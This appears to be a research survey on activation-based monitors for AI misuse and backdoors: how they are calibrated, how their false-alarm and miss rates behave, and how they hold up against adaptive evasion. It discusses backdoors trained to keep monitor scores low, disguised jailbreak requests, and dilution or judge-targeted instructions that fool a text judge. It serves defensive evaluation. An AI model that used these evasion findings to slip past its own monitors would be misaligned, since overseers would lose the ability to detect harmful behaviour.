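A limit on false alarms doesn't make a monitor useful, because calibration can't add information that the monitor's score lacks. A monitor that ignored the activations and flagged 3% of requests at random would meet the 5% limit and miss 97% of harmful requests. When Schirmer and colleagues calibrated two monitors to the same false alarm limit of about 30%, the one using scores from a specialised checking model caught more than 90% of wrong mathematics solutions. The one using the probabilities that the solving model had assigned to its own words caught only about half.

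To limit misses, designers need examples of the harm. Mootz and colleagues use conformal prediction for this in their maze experiment. For a permitted miss rate δ and n hazards that nobody used for training, they compute

k = δ(n + 1), rounded down,

and use the k-th smallest hazard score as the threshold. The filter refuses any action that scores at least this much. With 99 hazards and a permitted miss rate of 5%, k is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the threshold is the fifth-smallest score.

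A new hazard is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking of all the hazard scores, old and new. The filter misses it only if it takes one of the five lowest places, which has a probability of 5%. Calibration needs at least 19 hazards, because with fewer k would be zero. Like the weaker guarantee for false alarms, the 5% figure is an average over possible calibration sets.

The rule works for any score, however poor, but a poor score refuses more safe actions. Permitting fewer misses also raises that cost. Mootz and colleagues measured the share of safe actions that each of their three filters refused:

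| Permitted miss rate | World model | World model with labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 64.3% | 28.0% |
| 1% | 40.2% | 42.7% | 20.5% |
| 5% | 19.5% | 19.6% | 11.4% |
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

The better encoder is a clear advantage only when the permitted miss rate is low. At 20%, the three are about equal.

Misses accumulate over a task, as false alarms do. In the recorded data, 16.8% of the random actions were hazards. If a filter accepts 2% of hazards, about 0.34% of random actions are hazards that it accepts. Over 60 independent random actions, the chance that it accepts at least one hazard is about 18%.

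Designers can guarantee a limit on false alarms for almost any monitor because the benign recordings they need are usually plentiful. A limit on missed harms uses the same mathematics but requires examples of harm. These are easy to collect in a simulated maze, where a ball can hit a wall thousands of times, but a company may have few or no examples of an AI agent sabotaging its work. Designers can build a benign-fitted region without such examples, but they can't guarantee a limit on the share of harms it will miss.

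### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

The conformal guarantee assumes that the calibration scores and the new score are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent cases from one source meet this condition if the designers fixed the scoring rule before looking at the calibration set. Min and colleagues used the same 200 clean prompts to fit their region and set its threshold, so the guarantee doesn't cover their 10% false-alarm target, which the monitor exceeded.

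A calibration set also stops being representative when users bring new tasks or a model update changes the activations. For Gao's AgentDojo threshold, for example, the calibration cases gave an upper limit of 8.9% on the false positive rate with 95% confidence, but the rate on the test cases was 18.7%. More calibration cases from the same source would not have fixed this.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested one such shift. They set the thresholds of several jailbreak detectors to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, then ran the detectors on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to bake a bomb-shaped cake. The table shows results for four detectors that read activations and for SelfDefend, a language model that reads text.

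| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Ordinary prompts flagged | Harmless prompts with alarming words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect (similarity to a "refusal" direction) | 83% | 5% | 6% |
| HSF (small neural classifier) | 38% | 5% | 32% |
| Safety Polytope | 73% | 4% | 3% |
| MTK (Zhang and colleagues' own) | 95% | 5% | 2% |
| SelfDefend | 99% | 4% | 55% |

The rates on ordinary prompts were nearly identical and did not predict which detectors would fail on the others. Adding harmless prompts with alarming words to the training data lowered the rates in the last column for the first three detectors and SelfDefend, but the polytope then caught only 41% of jailbreaks and HSF only 23%.

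Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) compares each new prompt with 800 benign and 800 harmful reference prompts. At every layer, it ranks the reference prompts by distance from the new one and records the ranks of the nearest benign ones. An outlier detector fitted to benign prompts then flags unusual sequences of ranks. A quarter of the benign reference prompts contained alarming words, so MTK's 2% false-alarm rate doesn't show how it would handle a shift in prompts that its designers hadn't prepared for.

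Even without a shift, a guarantee across all cases may not hold within each group. At the 5% setting, Gao's text monitor flagged 2.7% of harmless AgentDojo cases overall but 14.3% of those that used the messaging service Slack. Misses can be uneven too, as when the maze filter met its overall limit but often missed the block. To guarantee a limit for each group, designers need enough calibration cases from each, and a group they didn't separate gets no guarantee of its own.

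### Published rates for the three kinds of region

The table lists false positive rates for each kind of region. The monitors had different tasks, thresholds and test data, so the rates can't be used to rank them.

| Region | Monitor | Harmless cases tested | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign-fitted | Min and colleagues, target 10% | Clean prompts | 12.5–22% |
| Mostly benign-fitted | Zhang and colleagues, target 5% | Ordinary prompts | 5% |
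| Label-fitted | Kramár and colleagues' window probe | Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% |
| | | Single questions about security | 6.7% |
| | | Longer conversations about security | 11.5% |
| Label-fitted | Gao's main activation monitor, target 10% | AgentDojo cases | 18.7% |
| Label-fitted | Cunningham and colleagues' probe with a text classifier | Production traffic | about 0.05% or less |
| Imposed | *GAVEL* | Everyday dialogues | 0.8% |
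| | | Chats with an assistant | 8.8% |
| Imposed | Mootz and colleagues, 2% of hazards accepted | Safe actions in a maze | 16–32% |

The window probe's false-alarm rate varied 16-fold at a single threshold and *GAVEL*'s varied 11-fold, depending on which harmless cases the researchers chose. The choice of test data therefore affects the published rates at least as much as the kind of region does. Some of the rates are also imprecise. All the published percentages for the longer security conversations are multiples of 1/61, so that test probably contained only 61 conversations. Seven false alarms in 61 conversations are compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 22%.

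Cunningham and colleagues report the lowest rate, 0.05%, but even then many alarms could be false. A million requests would produce 500 alarms, and if one request in 10,000 were harmful, at most 100 of the alarms could be correct.

The low rate also depends on the second classifier and on the narrow range of dangers the system covers. A benign-fitted monitor, which flags anything unusual, will probably raise more false alarms, but nobody has compared the three kinds of region on the same traffic with each catching the same share of harmful requests.

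### Calibrating a written rule

A written rule needs calibration even though it has no threshold for the rule as a whole, because its false positive rate depends on its detectors' errors and on how often harmless conversations meet its condition. Neither can be determined from the rule's wording. *GAVEL* tunes its detectors' thresholds on misuse conversations and lists needing no benign training data as an advantage. Nothing in that procedure limits false alarms on ordinary traffic, so the low rate it found on everyday dialogues is not guaranteed.

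Designers can get a guarantee for a set of rules in the same way as for a fitted region, by running the complete set on benign conversations that they didn't use to write or tune it. If none of 59 independent conversations raises an alarm, they can be 95% confident that the false positive rate is at most 5% on similar traffic. They have to test all the rules together because any one of them can raise an alarm.

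If the false-alarm rate is too high, they can use the graded score *GAVEL* defines for rules joined with AND. They would take the highest score any rule reaches in each benign conversation and use these maximums to set a single threshold, as Schirmer and colleagues do with the steps of a solution.

If the detectors and their thresholds stay the same, adding a condition to a rule with AND can only remove alarms, so the old limit on false alarms still holds without a new test. But the edited rule may miss more harm, so designers have to establish any limit on misses again. Adding an alternative with OR can only add alarms, so the rule still catches everything it used to, but designers have to measure its false alarms again.

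## How do the two kinds of region hold up against deliberate evasion?

A calibrated threshold limits errors only on cases that resemble the calibration cases, and an attacker looks for cases that don't. Misses also accumulate when someone can keep trying. If a monitor misses 2% of attempts and the attempts are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 50 gets through.

### Where each kind of region is exposed

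A safe region fitted to benign activity accepts harmful behavior whenever its activations resemble benign ones. Keenan and colleagues see this as a weakness of every detector that looks for unusual activations, because attackers can craft inputs that cause harm while keeping the activations in their normal range. Widening the region to avoid false alarms gives attackers a larger range of activations to use.

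A label-fitted region has the opposite problem. Its designers know what some harm looks like, but training doesn't determine where the boundary should run far from the examples. A linear probe's score doesn't change when activations move perpendicular to its direction. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) shows how much performance can fall. On familiar prompts, the activation monitors it tested had an AUROC of at least 0.998. On reworded prompts, at a false alarm rate of about one benign prompt in twenty, a monitor called Latent Guard caught 23% of the harmful prompts, while the models themselves refused 32%.

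A rule can miss a harm in two ways. The harm may not meet the written condition, as with the tax scam that promises a refund instead of making a threat, or it may meet the condition but fail to trigger one of the concept detectors. How much a missed concept matters depends on the formula. Suppose an attacker lowers the hit rate of each of two detectors to 80%, and their misses are independent. A rule that joins them with OR still catches 96% of cases, compared with 64% for one that uses AND. Designers add conditions with AND to reduce false alarms, but each added condition gives an attacker another way to defeat the rule.

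### Is detecting an attack easier than resisting it?

Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong, gives a reason to doubt that a monitor can detect tampering that fools the network it protects. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2.

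In this setting, a detector is a classifier f that may also reject an input. Let x be an unaltered image with the correct label y, and let d measure the distance between images. The detector is robust on x if f(x) = y and, for every altered image x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε, it either answers y or rejects x̂. Rejecting x counts as an error, so a detector that rejects every input is not robust.

The new classifier never rejects. Given an image x̂, it works as follows:

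1. It runs the detector on x̂. If the detector gives a label, the classifier returns that label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that image.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. The search always finds an image the detector accepts, because x itself is one and lies within ε/2 of x̂. The image x′ that it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector must either reject x′ or label it y. Since the detector accepted x′, the label is y. The classifier's error rate under attacks of size ε/2 is therefore no higher than the detector's under attacks of size ε.

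Error-correcting codes have the same factor of two. If a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes", the receiver can detect up to two flipped digits but correct only one.

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 gives a detector robust at ε. That detector rejects an image if the classifier gives any image within ε/2 of it a different label. It may therefore reject some unaltered images that the original classifier labelled correctly.

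The theorem lets researchers check claims about detectors against known results for classifiers. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors this way, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. One of the 12 was Kimin Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector. Its published results for changes of up to 20/255 of the brightness range per pixel implied a classifier with at least 81% accuracy under changes half as large, while the best known classifier reached 59%. Another detector's claim covered changes larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker within that limit could turn one digit into another. Most of the 14 had been tested only on fixed attacks that were not adapted to the detector, and stronger attacks later broke many of them.

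The argument for scepticism assumes that unlimited computing time when classifying wouldn't by itself make robust classification easy. It needs this assumption because the new classifier may have to search too many images to be practical. Tramèr considers the assumption likely, because existing methods seem to lack data more than computing power, but it isn't proved. The proof also covers only attackers who stay within ε, and it requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Tramèr notes that the usual measure of a sticker placed on an image doesn't obey it. The difficulty is greater for language models because, although researchers can count changed words, an attacker can rewrite the whole prompt.

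The theorem applies equally to both kinds of region, since it assumes nothing about what the detector reads or how it was built. It weakens one argument for benign-fitted regions, that noticing something unusual should be much easier than understanding what is wrong. At least for small changes to images, a detector that reliably caught every attack would contain enough information to undo attacks half as large.

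### Two meanings of "robust"

Tramèr uses "robustness" to mean a limit on missed attacks, but other work on monitors uses it to mean a limit on false alarms. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) addresses the excess alarms that the box and on/off monitors described earlier raised when small changes in lighting altered a vehicle's camera images on a laboratory track.

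For each training image, the new monitor computes bounds on the values each neuron could take if every input number changed by up to Δ, and includes the whole interval in the safe region. Suppose a neuron takes the values 2 and 5 on two training images, and the bounds are 1.7 to 2.4 for the first and 4.6 to 5.5 for the second. An ordinary box, which uses only the recorded values, runs from 2 to 5, and the enlarged one runs from 1.7 to 5.5. The enlargement guarantees that if the monitor raises an alarm, no training image lies within Δ of the new one.

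In the laboratory test, the false positive rate fell from 0.62% to 0.125%. The monitor detected unfamiliar conditions, such as darkness or ice on the track, about as often as before. Cheng also found that some monitors with no false alarms raised few warnings of any kind.

This guarantee can help an attacker. The theorem ensures that any adversarial example that differs from a training image by less than Δ will pass without an alarm, even if the network misclassifies it. A detector that is robust in Tramèr's sense would have to reject that example. Someone who reads that a monitor is "provably robust" therefore needs to know whether the proof shows that harmless inputs pass or that harmful inputs raise an alarm.

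### Rules against a judge that reads text

*GAVEL* tested its rules on misuse conversations disguised in three ways and compared the rules with GPT-4, which read the text and had the definitions behind the rules. The table shows the share of conversations each detected, averaged over the nine kinds of misuse.

| Conversations | Rules over activations | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 94% | 94% |
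| Diluted with harmless text | 94% | 23% |
| Containing instructions aimed at the judge | 94% | 56% |
| Reworded to be less conspicuous | 95% | 84% |

The first two disguises target a judge that reads text, so they predictably had little effect on the rules. Once an element has appeared, later harmless text can't remove it from the presence vector. Rewording is a fairer test, and there the gap is much smaller. It reverses for tax scams, where the rules caught 71% of the reworded versions, down from 86%, while GPT-4 caught 91% with the definitions and 100% without them. This is probably because the rule requires a threat, which a scammer trying to be subtle may leave out.

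The developers also tested a model instructed to promote a medical service while appearing to give neutral advice. A new rule caught 73% of these conversations with a false positive rate of 1%, while GPT-4 caught 24% with a false positive rate of 0%. This supports the idea that activations can reveal an aim that the text conceals, though the developers again wrote the rule and chose the scenario themselves.

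None of these tests targets the concept detectors. The developers say an attack could in theory cause harm without activating the relevant elements, but they leave this to future work. They expect such an attack to be difficult, because a scam that depends on a threat is less effective without one. This argument is reasonable for attacks that leave out the threat, but it doesn't cover attacks where the model makes the threat and the detector fails to recognise it.

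### A benign-fitted monitor against an informed attacker

Min and colleagues tested Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF) against an attacker who knows the whole method and trains a backdoor to keep the monitor's score low. They varied how much weight the attacker gave to avoiding detection and measured how often each of three backdoors still succeeded on Llama-3-8B:

| Weight on avoiding detection | BadNet | Sleeper | VPI |
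|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 2.0% | 0% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 4.0% | 76.5% |

Min and colleagues suggest that evasion is limited because a backdoor that has to look normal at every layer may stop working. The results for BadNet and Sleeper fit this explanation, but the VPI result doesn't. Because the attacker chooses the backdoor, VPI's 76.5% is a better guide to the risk than the average of about 32%. Reading all the layers did help, since Min and colleagues report that attackers completely evaded a version that read only one.

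The test covers only one model, one target behaviour, and attackers who can train the model. Min and colleagues leave open how LCF would fare against users who design jailbreaks or prompt injections to evade it.

### Probes against disguised requests

Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. They tested their monitors on publicly known jailbreaks and on requests for help with cyberattacks that another language model had disguised. A separate check confirmed that the disguised requests still led to harmful answers.

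| Monitor | Known jailbreaks missed | Disguised requests missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest ten-token window | 2.4% | 42.5% | 0.7% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 3.3% | 35.5% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro reading the text | 10.6% | 33.9% | 0.2% |

The two probes missed fewer known jailbreaks than the language models did but more of the disguised requests, so results on known jailbreaks poorly predicted which monitor would catch the most new ones. Every monitor was tested on the same disguised requests. An attacker who refined each request against a particular monitor would presumably evade it more often.

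### Functional attribution on a model trained to hide

Keenan and colleagues trained a language model so that its activations with and without a backdoor trigger were hard to tell apart, then tested detectors that define a region in representation space. Mahalanobis distance detected the backdoor with an AUROC of 0.660, and three other activation methods ranged from 0.365 to 0.910. Their own functional attribution method, which doesn't define such a region, reached 1.000.

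This is good evidence that a signal from outside the activations can remain detectable when attackers hide the one inside them. It is weak evidence about which method is harder to evade, because the training in this test was designed to defeat activation detectors, not functional attribution. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that knowing how a detector works could help attackers avoid it.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

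No published study appears to have attacked all three kinds of region with equal effort. *GAVEL* compared rules with a classifier of activations on ordinary conversations but not on disguised ones. Min and colleagues compared LCF with LLMScan on the same jailbreaks. LLMScan's AUROC was higher by an average of 0.16 on Llama-3 and 0.03 on Qwen2.5-14B, but it was trained on labelled examples of those attacks, and nobody had designed the jailbreaks to evade either detector. In tests on small language models, *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) found that a learned monitor resisted an attack aimed at it, whereas one based on a fixed vocabulary of safety words failed at two model sizes. This doesn't settle the question, because a word list is much cruder than a rule over trained detectors.

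A better experiment could follow the design of *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026). That paper compares a monitor that depends on a secret key with a probe trained on the same data and layers, so any difference should come from the key. It also sets thresholds in advance on held-out benign data and marks which attacks use knowledge of the monitor. To compare safe regions in the same way, researchers could take one version of one model, fit an ellipsoid to the benign recordings, train a probe on benign and harmful ones, and build a rule from concept detectors that read the same layers. The texts used to train those detectors would count towards the rule's data, since they are labelled examples too.

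A fair comparison would need each monitor to have the same false positive rate on the same benign traffic, because otherwise the strictest monitor looks the most robust. Of the probes Kramár and colleagues tested, the one that missed the fewest disguised requests (3.9%) also flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts.

The attackers should have the same knowledge, computing budget and number of attempts against every monitor, but design a separate attack for each. A fixed set of attacks favours monitors the attacks weren't designed to evade, as in the tests of *GAVEL* and functional attribution. An attempt should count as a success only if it evades the monitor and still causes the intended harm. Real attackers use whatever works, so the result for the best attack matters more than the average across attacks.

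The choice of harms alone could decide the outcome, so the experiment should include harms that neither the rule nor the training examples cover. It should report the results for these separately from those for anticipated harms, and let attackers switch between the two kinds. If successful attacks are rare, the experiment would need many attempts. Even the 198,000 red-teaming attempts on Anthropic's system with a probe were too few to establish that it was more robust than its predecessor.
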